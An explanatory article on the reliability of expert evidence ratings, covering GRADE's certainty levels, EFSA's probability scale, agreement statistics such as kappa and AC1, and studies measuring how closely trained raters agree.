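# How reliably expert panels rate the certainty of evidence: GRADE, food safety and AI hazards

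## What do evidence raters judge, and how is their agreement measured?

Governments, hospitals and regulators often act on research that few of their staff have time to read, so expert panels read it for them and rate how certain the evidence makes each conclusion. Medical panels mostly choose among four grades of certainty, while panels at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on food risks, state probabilities. Anyone who relies on a rating assumes that another competent panel would have given much the same one. Researchers can test this by giving the same evidence to several raters, who work separately, and comparing their ratings. Agreement also matters for panels that rate evidence on AI hazards, a field in which experts disagree sharply.

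Whether a reviewer marks evidence down as imprecise can depend on how large a benefit the review is asking about. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with trials of corticosteroids, a class of anti-inflammatory drugs, in patients with pneumonia. The pooled trials show 29 fewer deaths per 1000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. If the question is whether the drugs prevent any deaths, the whole interval lies on the side of benefit, so the reviewer has no reason to mark the evidence down for imprecision. If the question is whether they prevent at least 10 deaths per 1000, part of the interval falls short of that threshold and the reviewer marks the evidence down. If the threshold is 5 deaths per 1000, the whole interval exceeds it and the reviewer again has no reason to mark the evidence down.

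An expert on a food-safety panel may have to estimate how much of a chemical people consume in their food. Diet surveys are incomplete and laboratories have tested only some foods, so the expert cannot be sure of a single figure but can give a probability instead. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a less than 10% probability that mean exposure exceeds 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. The reviewer and the food-safety expert both base a judgment on published figures, and an equally competent colleague might judge differently.

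### The four levels of GRADE

The reviewer in the pneumonia example is using GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a method that an international working group began developing in 2000. More than 100 organizations, including the World Health Organization, have since adopted it, according to *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024). This chapter is from the handbook of Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews, which collect all the research on a question and pool it where possible. Cochrane requires its reviewers to make a GRADE assessment.

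The reviewer rates the certainty of evidence, meaning how confident one can be that an estimated effect is close to the true one. Older papers call this the "quality" or "strength" of evidence, and the *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) treats the terms as interchangeable. The table below gives the four levels. The definitions of high and moderate follow Cochrane's *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021), and those of low and very low follow a Japanese clinical guideline, *Peritoneal Dialysis Guidelines 2019 Part 2*. The right-hand column gives the plain wording that Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues recommend for patients and clinicians.

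| Level | What the raters believe | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect lies close to the estimate | The treatment has an important benefit |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close, but may be substantially different | The treatment likely has an important benefit |
| Low | The true effect may be very different from the estimate | The treatment may have an important benefit |
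| Very low | The estimate deserves almost no confidence | We are very uncertain whether the treatment has a benefit |

The definitions themselves are open to interpretation. For the lowest level, the Japanese guideline adds that the panel believes the true effect differs greatly from the estimate. A panel using that definition claims that the estimate is wrong, whereas the wording in the table only admits ignorance. The meaning of "close" is also loose. In Core GRADE, a simplified version of the method that several of its leading developers published in 2025, raters instead state their confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a chosen threshold or within a chosen range. Suppose the true effect of corticosteroids in pneumonia were 12 fewer deaths per 1000. The pooled estimate of 29 would be far off, but a rater who had expressed confidence in a benefit of at least 10 would have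 been right.

Reviewers rate the certainty of evidence separately for each outcome, so a single review may contain several different ratings. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues print the summary table from a review of compression stockings on long flights. For blood clots without symptoms, nine trials with 2637 passengers showed a 90% reduction in risk, and the reviewers rated the evidence high. For clots in superficial veins, the confidence interval included a small increase in risk, and they rated the evidence moderate. They rated the evidence on swollen legs low because the investigators had measured swelling on an unvalidated scale and knew who wore the stockings.

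### From study design to final rating

Raters first choose a starting level of certainty based on the design of the studies. Evidence from randomized trials, in which chance decides who receives the treatment, starts at high. Evidence from non-randomized studies starts at low, because people who receive a treatment often differ from those who do not in ways that affect their health. Raters who assess non-randomized studies with ROBINS-I, a detailed instrument for finding bias in such studies, may instead start the evidence at high. They should then normally take off two levels for the lack of randomization, which also brings it to low.

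From the starting level, raters go through five domains, the separate aspects that can lower a rating.

Risk of bias concerns flaws in how investigators designed or ran the studies, such as doctors knowing which patients had received the drug, or large numbers of patients dropping out. Almost every body of evidence mixes studies at higher and lower risk. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) advises lowering the rating when studies at high risk of bias dominate the pooled result, and suggests possible cut-offs of more than 65%, or at least 55%, of the statistical weight. Reviewers must first decide which studies count as high-risk. The paper describes one review team that classed a trial as high-risk for a single bad item on the checklist, a second that required two bad items out of seven, and a third that required three out of eight.

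Inconsistency means that the studies found different effects that nobody can explain. Studies of surgery to clear the carotid artery in the neck gave mixed results until reviewers separated the patients into two groups. Patients with symptoms and severe narrowing benefited, while patients without symptoms and with moderate narrowing did not. The reviewers then rated the evidence for each group separately and lowered neither rating for inconsistency.

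Indirectness means that the studies addressed a somewhat different question from the one being asked. For example, the trials may have enrolled mostly people with diabetes when the question is about heart patients in general, or measured a laboratory value instead of an illness that patients would notice.

The pneumonia example concerns imprecision, the domain that covers wide confidence intervals caused by too few patients or events. Raters lower the certainty level when the interval crosses their chosen threshold, usually by two levels if it includes both an important benefit and an important harm. When an effect is suspiciously large, they also compare the sample size with the number of patients that one properly planned trial would have needed, because early trials with spectacular results often fail to replicate.

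Publication bias occurs when studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues cite an investigation of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency considered 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable; 22 of these were never published, and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. Few raters have a regulator's files to compare with the journals, so they are usually guessing whether publication bias is present.

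Raters lower the certainty of evidence by one level for a problem they call serious and by two for a very serious one. They can take off at most three levels in total, and the lowest possible rating is very low. In a review of probiotics for children on antibiotics, for example, the reviewers rated the evidence on diarrhea in children under five as moderate, taking off one level because the trials had lost many participants. For children over five, they took off a second level because there were few cases and the confidence interval included both appreciable benefit and appreciable harm, which left the rating at low.

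Ratings can also go up, mostly for non-randomized studies. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues list three grounds: a large effect, an effect that grows with the dose, and cases where any remaining bias would have hidden the effect rather than produced it. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues suggest considering one level up when a treatment or exposure at least doubles or halves the risk, and two levels when it changes the risk more than fivefold. Studies of infants who slept on their fronts found odds of sudden death 4.46 times those of infants who slept on their backs, which merits one level. A dose-response pattern calls for more caution. Several studies once found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer, but the cause was smoking, and heavier smokers also drank more coffee.

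Two people following GRADE's procedure could reach the same result only up to a point, and its developers do not regard it as an algorithm. Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues write that GRADE does not remove the need for judgment and that raters will sometimes have legitimate disagreements. Its structure makes those disagreements visible. Clarity Research's *Core GRADE*, a page of advice from the team behind the 2025 version, states that ratings should reflect the "educated, thoughtful gestalts" of the people making them. If a rater's intuition is lower than the level the rules seem to give, the page advises the rater to conclude that he or she has misapplied the rules. Even the starting level depends on labelling each study's design correctly, and *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* (Kolaski, Logan and Ioannidis, 2023) notes that trained methodologists often disagree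 about those labels.

This structure also means that raters can agree on the final level while disagreeing on the domains. One reviewer may take a level off for bias and another may take a level off for imprecision, and both will arrive at moderate. A study that compared only their final ratings would record perfect agreement. Researchers therefore usually measure agreement on each domain as well as overall.

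### The approximate probability scale

EFSA's experts express uncertainty about a conclusion as a probability. When they cannot give a precise figure, which is often, Benford and colleagues recommend that they choose from a standard list of ranges, adapted from one that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses. This list is the approximate probability scale. Its middle range, 33–66%, means "about as likely as not", and the table pairs each higher range with its opposite.

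| Higher range | Term | Opposite range | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66–90% | Likely | 10–33% | Unlikely |
| 90–95% | Very likely | 5–10% | Very unlikely |
| 95–99% | Extremely likely | 1–5% | Extremely unlikely |
| 99–100% | Almost certain | 0–1% | Almost impossible |

Experts may combine neighboring ranges, choose a different range, or say only that something is more likely than not (above 50%). An expert who cannot rule out any part of the scale reports the matter as inconclusive. Under the guidance, experts should choose by the numbers and use the words to help communicate the result, always printed with their range. They should also avoid confusing uncertainty with variability. For example, the scale can express the probability that more than 5% of children exceed a safe dose, but not the percentage of children who do.

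GRADE and EFSA's scale are easy to confuse because they share vocabulary. On EFSA's scale, "likely" means a probability of 66–90%, while GRADE's plain wording uses "likely" for moderate certainty and attaches no number to it. Low certainty in GRADE means that the estimate is a poor guide to the true effect, which might be larger or smaller. It does not mean that the treatment has a low probability of working. GRADE produces four ordered categories, whereas food-safety experts produce numbers or ranges of numbers, so measuring agreement requires different statistics for each.

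### Agreeing, being right, and agreeing across panels

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which raters working separately on the same material give the same ratings. Validity is the degree to which the ratings are right. Two reviewers may both rate the certainty of evidence "high" and be wrong if neither suspects that a manufacturer has withheld its unsuccessful trials. But if one rates the certainty for an outcome high and the other rates it low, at least one of them has misjudged it, so poor reliability limits how valid the ratings can be.

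Checking validity requires evidence from outside the ratings. With GRADE, one could check whether later and larger studies confirm estimates rated high more often than estimates rated low. Probabilities allow a more precise test, since about 80% of the conclusions to which an expert gives 80% should turn out to be true. Benford and colleagues insist that every question be defined well enough that someone could, at least in principle, determine the answer, because otherwise nobody could score the probability. Reliability is much easier to measure because it requires only a second rater, which is one reason to start with studies of reliability.

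Between-panel agreement is the degree to which separate panels give the same final rating to the same evidence. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues advise that, ideally, two people assess the evidence independently and then reach a consensus on any lowering of the rating. At EFSA, a working group typically drafts the assessment, and a larger panel reviews and adopts it, taking responsibility for the final text. In both cases, the published rating is the product of discussion. The members of a panel agree with its published rating almost by definition, so their agreement is little evidence that a different group would have published the same one. Agreement between panels may be higher than agreement among individuals, because discussion corrects slips and gives an odd opinion less weight, or lower, because a confident chair or shared training within a panel can lead different panels to different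 ratings.

To measure how far individual experts agree, researchers have to collect their ratings before the discussion starts. EFSA's guidance calls for a record of the experts' names, reasoning and judgments, but not of who said what, so an outsider cannot trace one expert's judgments across questions. To measure how far panels agree, researchers need at least two panels that have rated the same outcomes without seeing each other's work, which few organizations would ordinarily pay for.

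### Percentage agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items that two raters rate the same. But it includes agreement that happens by chance. Two raters who ignored the evidence and each tossed a coin to choose between "low" and "high" would still agree on about half the items.

Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the greatest agreement beyond chance that was possible:

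kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and negative values mean that the raters agree less often than chance would give. The value therefore depends on how one calculates chance agreement. Cohen's method bases it on how often each rater gives each rating. If one rater says "low" for 55% of the outcomes and the other for 50%, and they kept to those rates but ignored the evidence, they would both say "low" for 0.55 × 0.50 = 27.5% of the outcomes.

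An invented example shows how much this step matters. Two reviewers grade 100 outcomes in each of two sets of evidence, A and B. To keep the arithmetic short, they use only two levels, low and high.

| | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers choose low | 45 | 80 |
| Both reviewers choose high | 40 | 5 |
| Reviewer 1 low, reviewer 2 high | 10 | 10 |
| Reviewer 1 high, reviewer 2 low | 5 | 5 |
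| Percentage agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| AC1 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In Table A, reviewer 1 chooses low 55 times and reviewer 2 chooses it 50 times. Chance agreement is 0.55 × 0.50 for low plus 0.45 × 0.50 for high, which comes to 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

In Table B, the reviewers again match on 85 outcomes and differ on 15, with the same split of 10 and 5. But reviewer 1 chooses low 90 times and reviewer 2 chooses it 85 times. Chance agreement rises to (0.90 × 0.85) + (0.10 × 0.15) = 0.78, so kappa falls to (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.32, less than half its value in Table A.

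Both sets have the same number of mismatches, but nearly all the evidence in the second set is weak. This is common in medicine, where a review may contain dozens of outcomes and hardly any that deserve a high rating.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1, an alternative to kappa that is lowered less when most ratings fall in one category. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two categories, chance agreement is twice the product of the average shares of items that raters put in each category. In Table A, the average share of low ratings is 0.525, so chance agreement is 2 × 0.525 × 0.475 = 0.499, and AC1 is (0.85 − 0.499) / (1 − 0.499) = 0.70. In Table B, the average share is 0.875, so chance agreement is 2 × 0.875 × 0.125 = 0.219, and AC1 is (0.85 − 0.219) / (1 − 0.219) = 0.81.

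So as the mix becomes more lopsided, kappa falls and AC1 rises, and each change can be justified. Of the 55 outcomes in Table A that at least one reviewer rated high, both reviewers rated 40 high. In Table B, both did so for only 5 of 20. That should worry a reader who wants to know whether the reviewers can identify the rare piece of strong evidence, and kappa reflects this problem while AC1 does not. But if nearly all the evidence really is weak, the reviewers were both right 80 times when they rated it so, and those agreements count for very little in kappa. Neither coefficient can distinguish reviewers who recognize weak evidence from reviewers who call everything weak out of habit.

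Kappa is uninformative in the extreme case where one reviewer gives every item the same rating. Observed and chance agreement are then equal, so kappa is zero however often the two reviewers match. If both reviewers give every item that same rating, kappa is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012) encountered this problem in *From the Trenches* when they tested GRADE on three of their own systematic reviews, and they reported percentage agreement for the affected domains instead.

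### Near misses and numerical ratings

Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike, so two raters who choose high and moderate count as disagreeing just as much as two who choose high and very low. This is too strict for GRADE's ordered levels, and weighted kappa gives partial credit for ratings that are close. With linear weights on four levels, ratings one level apart get two thirds of the credit for a full match, ratings two levels apart get one third, and ratings three levels apart get none. With quadratic weights, the credits are eight ninths, five ninths and zero. Weighted kappa uses the same formula as plain kappa but includes these credits in both the observed and the chance agreement.

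Plain and weighted kappa can differ widely for the same ratings. For example, two reviewers might each rate 100 outcomes, using each of the four levels 25 times. If they agree on 60 outcomes and are exactly one level apart on the other 40, plain kappa is 0.47, kappa with linear weights is 0.68, and kappa with quadratic weights is 0.84. If all 40 disagreements were instead between high and very low, plain kappa would still be 0.47, but it would be 0.04 with linear weights and −0.44 with quadratic weights. Weighted kappa is more informative for GRADE, provided the researchers state which weights they used.

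The intraclass correlation is the usual measure of agreement for numerical ratings, such as experts' probabilities. It is the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from real differences among the items, rather than from differences among the raters or random error. The value is 1 if the experts all agree on the probability of each conclusion and those probabilities vary from one conclusion to the next.

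The intraclass correlation has several versions, including one that measures consistency and one that measures absolute agreement. Suppose one expert gives three conclusions probabilities of 12%, 37% and 62%, and another gives the same conclusions 42%, 67% and 92%. The consistency version is 1 because it ignores the constant 30-point gap between the experts, while the absolute agreement version counts the gap and is 0.58. On EFSA's scale, the two experts would have used different terms for all three conclusions, so only the absolute agreement version is suitable for readers who act on the published probability.

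The intraclass correlation has a version of the problem in Table B, because it depends on how much the items differ as well as on the size of the raters' errors. If the true differences among items have a standard deviation of 20 points and the raters' errors have one of 10 points, the coefficient is 400 / (400 + 100), or 0.80. If the same raters are equally accurate on a set of conclusions whose true differences have a standard deviation of 10 points, the coefficient falls to 100 / (100 + 100), or 0.50.

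### The verbal bands

Most published studies also describe their coefficients in words. Hartling and colleagues used the customary labels: 0.00 is poor, 0.01–0.20 slight, 0.21–0.40 fair, 0.41–0.60 moderate, 0.61–0.80 substantial, and 0.81–1.00 almost perfect. These bands come from a 1977 paper by the biostatisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. The bands are not based on any calculation of what doctors or regulators need. A kappa of 0.61 between two reviewers may be ample for deciding which studies to read first but far too low for deciding whether to withdraw a drug.

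In the invented examples, the label for the same ratings changes with the statistic and its weights. Agreement on the 100 pairs of ratings in Table B is "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. Agreement between the reviewers who were one level apart on 40 outcomes is "moderate", "substantial" or "almost perfect", depending on the weights. Sampling error also makes the labels uncertain. By the simplest approximation, the 95% confidence interval for kappa in Table B runs from about 0.00 to 0.64, which covers every band from poor to substantial, and many studies of GRADE have rated fewer than 100 outcomes.

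Readers cannot rank two studies by comparing their agreement coefficients alone. If kappa is 0.32 in one study and 0.70 in another, the second may have had better raters or clearer instructions, or only a more even mix of strong and weak evidence. To tell these explanations apart, a reader needs the full table of who rated what or, failing that, the percentage agreement, the share of items in each category, and the name of the coefficient and its weights. Comparisons within a single study are more reliable when the same raters, or raters assigned at random, grade the same outcomes under two procedures.

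### How reliable is an average of several raters?

Panels exist partly because several heads should be steadier than one. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, puts a figure on the gain. If r is the reliability of a single rater, expressed as an intraclass correlation or an ordinary correlation between raters, then the reliability of the average of k raters is

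R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If each rating is the sum of the item's true value and the rater's error, reliability is the variance of the true values divided by the total variance. Averaging k people's ratings leaves the true value unchanged but divides the error variance by k, because errors in opposite directions cancel. With a modest single-rater reliability of 0.40, the average of two raters has a reliability of 0.57, the average of five 0.77, and the average of ten 0.87, so by this calculation a panel can be reliable even when its individual members are not.

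The calculation assumes that the raters' errors are independent, and on a real panel they may not be. Members may have trained in the same department, read the same influential review, or listened to each other before writing down their ratings. Averaging does not cancel the errors they share. Suppose that real differences among the items account for 40% of the variance in individual ratings, each person's own error for another 40%, and a bias shared by the whole panel, favorable on some items and unfavorable on others, for the remaining 20%. The ratings of any two members would then correlate at 0.60, and the formula would give a reliability of 0.94 for the average of ten. But that average would correlate at only about 0.63 with the average from a second panel of ten that had its own shared bias. Adding members to both panels could not raise that correlation above 0.67, because the new members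 would share their panel's bias.

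## How closely do trained raters agree when they apply GRADE?

Trained raters who apply GRADE to the same evidence agree much better than chance but far from perfectly. In the main tests since 2013, most agreement coefficients for individual raters lie between about 0.5 and 0.7, compared with 0.40 in the method's first trial in 2005. GRADE's developers ran or co-wrote several of these tests. In most of the tests, other people had already done part of the raters' work by summarizing the studies or settling some of the domains.

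### The 2005 pilot

GRADE's developers began by measuring their own agreement. For *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations* (2005), Atkins, Briss and colleagues prepared evidence profiles for 12 medical questions, such as whether antibiotics help in sinusitis. Each profile was a set of tables giving the number and design of the studies behind each outcome, any flaws in them, and the size of the effect. Seventeen members of the GRADE working group, all of them authors of the paper, graded the profiles separately.

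Kappa for the judges' ratings of 46 outcomes was 0.395. For the overall grade on each question it was lower, at 0.270, because the judges also disagreed about which outcomes mattered most. For individual questions, kappa ranged from −0.08 to 0.82.

The mix of outcomes explains much of that range. On antiplatelet drugs after a heart attack, all 17 judges rated the evidence high for two outcomes, and 15 of them rated it moderate for the third. The judges largely agreed on how the outcomes differed, so kappa was 0.82. On hormone replacement therapy, 11 of 13 judges chose high and two chose moderate for each of seven outcomes. Any two judges had a 72% chance of giving the same rating, but kappa was −0.08 because the ratings did not vary between outcomes.

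When the judges met to discuss their ratings, they reached consensus on all but five of 48 outcomes. The group's final rating was sometimes one that few or none of the judges had given individually. In a comparison of two classes of antidepressant, the rate of fatal poisoning was 1 per 100,000 patients a year with one class and 58 with the other. Thirteen judges had rated this evidence low or very low and four had rated it moderate, but the group settled on moderate because the association was so strong. No judge had rated the overall evidence on the tuberculosis vaccine high, but the group settled on high after adopting a new rule for combining outcomes that all point the same way. Another panel with the same individual ratings might not have thought of that rule, and would then have published a lower grade.

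The 0.40 figure applies to a draft of GRADE. The judges disagreed most often about when data were too sparse, a term nobody had defined, and found that the profiles left out information they needed. The developers then added footnotes to explain each judgment and wrote more precise criteria, including definitions of a strong and a very strong association.

### GRADE against intuition

A later experiment tested whether GRADE produces more agreement than unaided judgment. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, recruited 10 students of health research methods and 15 members of the GRADE working group. After two training exercises, each person worked alone on 16 outcomes, recording an overall impression of the evidence for each outcome before grading it with GRADE. The researchers then paired the raters at random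 and asked each pair for a consensus rating. In a conference abstract, Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2012), in *The Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation Reliability Study (the GRADERS)*, add that the people who analyzed the ratings did not know who had given them.

With intuition alone, the reliability for two raters was 0.31 among the students (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.42) and 0.27 among the working group members (0.19 to 0.37). With GRADE, it rose to 0.66 among the students (0.56 to 0.75) and 0.72 among the members (0.61 to 0.79). Experience made little difference. The members agreed no better than the students when using intuition, and the two groups' intervals overlap widely under GRADE.

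The design leaves some doubt about how much of the gain came from GRADE. Everyone rated by intuition first and with GRADE second, so the second rating also benefited from another look at the evidence. A control group that rated twice by intuition would have shown how much the second look contributed. But the raters had already completed their training when they gave their intuitive ratings and may have had GRADE's criteria in mind, in which case the measured gain would understate GRADE's effect.

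GRADE's starting levels can also produce agreement by themselves. Suppose half of the outcomes in a test come from randomized trials and half from non-randomized studies, and each rater tosses a coin to decide whether to take off one level. The reliability of a single rating would be 0.80 even though no rater had assessed the evidence, because the gap between the starting levels is large compared with the effect of the coin. How much this inflated Mustafa and colleagues' result depends on how many of their 16 outcomes came from each kind of study.

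### How reliable is one rater?

The coefficients of 0.66 and 0.72 probably describe the reliability of two raters' average score, rather than the agreement between one rater and another. Mustafa and colleagues also give higher figures for three raters (0.80 and 0.74) and four raters (0.84 and 0.79). Adding raters does not make any two of them agree better, so a coefficient of agreement between individuals should stay about the same. The reliability of an average, however, rises at the rate that the Spearman–Brown formula gives.

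If 0.66 and 0.72 are the reliabilities of two-rater averages, the formula gives the reliability for any other number of raters. The two middle columns of the table below were calculated this way from the published coefficients and are not results from the study.

| Ratings averaged | Students, by formula | Working group, by formula | Published figures, in printed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.56 | – |
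| 2 | 0.66 (starting point) | 0.72 (starting point) | 0.66 and 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 and 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.84 and 0.79 |

The published figures for three and four raters match the formula to within 0.01 only if one swaps the two groups' results. The abstract gives the students' result first for two raters, but seems to give the working group's first for three and four. Read in the printed order, adding a third rater would raise the students' figure from 0.66 to 0.80 but the working group's only from 0.72 to 0.74. That is hard to explain, so a mistake in the order is more likely.

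By this calculation, a single rating has a reliability of about 0.49 for a student and 0.56 for a working group member. Converting the published intervals in the same way gives ranges of 0.39 to 0.60 for students and 0.44 to 0.65 for members. Meader, King and colleagues (2014), in *A checklist designed to aid consistency and reproducibility of GRADE assessments*, support this reading by describing the agreement between individual raters in both groups as moderate, the usual label for values from 0.41 to 0.60.

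About half the variation in one person's ratings reflects real differences among the outcomes, and the rest comes from the rater. If ratings on the four-level scale have a standard deviation of one level, two students grading the same outcome would typically be about one level apart. For example, a patient might be told that a treatment "likely" helps based on one student's rating, but that it "may" help based on the other's.

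GRADE is still much more reliable than intuition. The same conversion gives a single intuitive rating a reliability of 0.18 for students and 0.16 for working group members. Matching the reliability of one student using GRADE would require averaging the intuitive ratings of about four students, and matching one working group member using GRADE would require averaging those of about seven members.

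Mustafa and colleagues conclude that two raters can reliably assess the evidence with GRADE. That conclusion applies to the average of two separate ratings, not to a review graded by one person. They also report that reliability did not improve when pairs reached a consensus, whereas Meader and colleagues write that consensus did raise agreement among the working group members. Both could be right if they use different baselines. The consensus ratings of two pairs may agree better than the ratings of two individuals, but no better than the pairs' averaged ratings would, in which case discussion added nothing beyond the benefit of a second rater.

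### A guideline panel with two hours of lectures

The participants in Mustafa's experiment were specialists or future specialists in research methods, but many members of guideline panels are doctors who have never used GRADE. Kumar, Miladinovic and colleagues (2016), in *GRADE guidelines system is reproducible when instructions are clearly operationalized*, studied a real panel of this kind at the American Association of Blood Banks. The panel had to decide when to give platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot, to patients who have too few. Doctors can give them in advance to prevent bleeding, or wait until it starts.

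Eighteen members heard two one-hour lectures on GRADE, received an evidence profile summarizing the results of a systematic review, and completed an online questionnaire. They rated the quality of the evidence and the other factors that GRADE panels weigh before making a recommendation. A GRADE recommendation has a direction, for or against a treatment, and a strength, strong or weak. Strength depends on how sure the panel is that the benefits outweigh the harms and burdens. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was as follows.

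| Judgment | Weighted kappa | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend for or against | 0.74 | 0.33–0.91 |
| Quality of evidence | 0.68 | 0.54–0.84 |
| Patients' values and preferences | 0.44 | 0.31–0.56 |
| Balance of benefits and harms | 0.40 | 0.25–0.57 |
| Strong or weak recommendation | 0.39 | 0.18–0.68 |
| Use of resources | 0.28 | 0.12–0.42 |

Kumar and colleagues suggest that members agreed best on the quality of evidence and the direction of the recommendation because GRADE has the most detailed instructions for those two judgments. The material members were given may also have mattered, since a profile of clinical trials contains a lot about the quality of evidence but usually little about costs or patients' wishes. Members would have had to judge those from their own experience.

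Judges in the 2005 pilot also agreed more closely on the evidence than on what to do about it. Of the 17 judges who assessed antibiotics for sinusitis, 11 rated the overall evidence moderate and six rated it low, so no two differed by more than one level. But eight leaned towards giving the antibiotics, seven leaned against, and two were undecided. A panel's advice can therefore be hard to predict even when its members agree closely on the certainty of the evidence.

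The kappa of 0.68 for quality of evidence is surprisingly high. It measures agreement between individual members, so the closest comparison in Mustafa's study is the single-rater figure of 0.49 or 0.56. By that comparison, doctors with two hours of lectures would have agreed with one another better than members of the GRADE working group did. Differences in the statistics and the outcomes may partly explain this.

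The evidence profile is another likely reason. It usually contains a specialist's judgment on every domain, and often the resulting grade. Members who see these judgments may do little more than endorse them, in which case the kappa would measure how readily they accept a specialist's view. However, supplying judgments does not guarantee agreement. The judges in the 2005 pilot also received judgments on study flaws and consistency, with instructions not to second-guess them, and their kappa was only 0.40. But their profiles contained no grade and few explanations.

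The blood-bank study followed one panel on one topic. Gordon Guyatt and Holger Schünemann, two of GRADE's leading developers, were among its five authors and among the 35 on Mustafa's paper. Developers know how to teach the method properly, but they also have a reason to hope it works. Their studies are probably a better guide to what GRADE can achieve under good conditions than to what it achieves in an ordinary review team.

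### Networks of treatments

Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), a group in Milan, tested GRADE on harder material in *Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development, and Evaluation and Confidence in Network Meta-Analysis*. They used four network meta-analyses, which compare many treatments at once. If some trials compare drug A with a placebo and others compare drug B with a placebo, the analysis can estimate how A compares with B even if no trial has tested them against each other. The rater must judge these indirect comparisons as well as the direct ones, and check whether the two conflict.

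The study compared GRADE with CINeMA (Confidence in Network Meta-Analysis), a rival tool with the same four levels and very similar domains. GRADE users assess the comparisons one at a time by hand, while CINeMA users load the data into a web application that applies fixed rules to the whole network.

The assessors were thirteen people who had taken a course on network meta-analysis at the University of Milan. Minozzi and colleagues randomly assigned them to four groups of three or four, and each group applied GRADE to one network and CINeMA to another. The researchers measured agreement with Gwet's AC, using linear weights. The table shows the results for each network, as reported in the conference talk *Comparison between CINeMA and GRADE to assess the certainty of evidence* (Minozzi, Cinquini and Del Giovane, 2024).

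| Network | Studies | Treatments | AC, GRADE | AC, CINeMA | Median hours, GRADE | Median hours, CINeMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs for seizures | 16 | 6 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder | 16 | 6 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Drugs and surgery for obesity | 61 | 9 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Drugs to prevent a second stroke | 39 | 15 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 8.0 | 5.6 |

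With only three or four assessors per cell, the differences among the GRADE results mean little. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.23 to 0.76 for the seizure network and from 0.52 to 0.88 for the stroke network. The AC values also aren't directly comparable with the kappas from the blood-bank study, because AC can be higher than kappa for the same ratings.

Agreement between assessors using CINeMA fell to no better than chance on the stroke network. Software that applies fixed rules should give identical answers to identical inputs, so the assessors presumably differed in the files, settings or judgments they entered. Battain, Lamiani and colleagues (2026), in *An exploratory descriptive survey on the use of GRADE and CINeMA*, asked the same 13 people about their experience. They commented on technical difficulties 18 times for CINeMA and three times for GRADE. They liked CINeMA's speed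 but found it hard to see how the software had reached its conclusions. They found GRADE transparent but slow and open to subjective judgment.

The contrast between 0.70 and 0.02 is still weak evidence that raters agree more closely when using GRADE than when using CINeMA. Four people applied CINeMA to the stroke network and three others applied GRADE, so one or two confused users could have caused much of the gap.

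Because separate groups rated each network, the study also gives a rough indication of agreement between groups. For each comparison, Minozzi and colleagues took the median rating from the GRADE group and from the CINeMA group, and calculated how well the medians matched. The coefficient was 1 for seizures, 0.90 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, 0.68 for obesity and 0.42 for stroke. The medians for seizures matched perfectly even though members of each group often disagreed among themselves, as one would expect if individual errors partly cancel. For stroke, the rating a reader received could have depended on which group did the work. The groups used different tools, so it is impossible to tell how much of that difference came from the raters.

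The assessors had less to disagree about than reviewers who start from scratch, because they took the ratings for risk of bias and indirectness from the original reviews and the researchers fixed the thresholds for imprecision in advance. That probably raised agreement, while the complexity of the networks and the assessors' inexperience probably lowered it. Only six of the 13 assessors had used GRADE before, and only two had used CINeMA. The only relevant interest the three leaders declared was that Cinzia Del Giovane had co-authored publications on CINeMA, the rival tool.

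Grading the stroke network with GRADE took a median of eight hours, so a panel that wanted a second person to repeat the work would need another full day. Times varied widely between raters, with an interquartile range of 95 minutes to almost 22 hours for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

### Checking a computer's rating

Software can save much of that time by proposing a rating for people to check. Kamso, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *Paper 1*, tried this on two network meta-analyses of treatments for rheumatoid arthritis. They wrote decision rules for risk of bias, indirectness and inconsistency, and a program used them to suggest a rating for each of 374 direct comparisons. Two raters independently looked at the data and confirmed or changed each suggestion. Their agreement was almost perfect, with an AC1 of 0.96 to 1.00.

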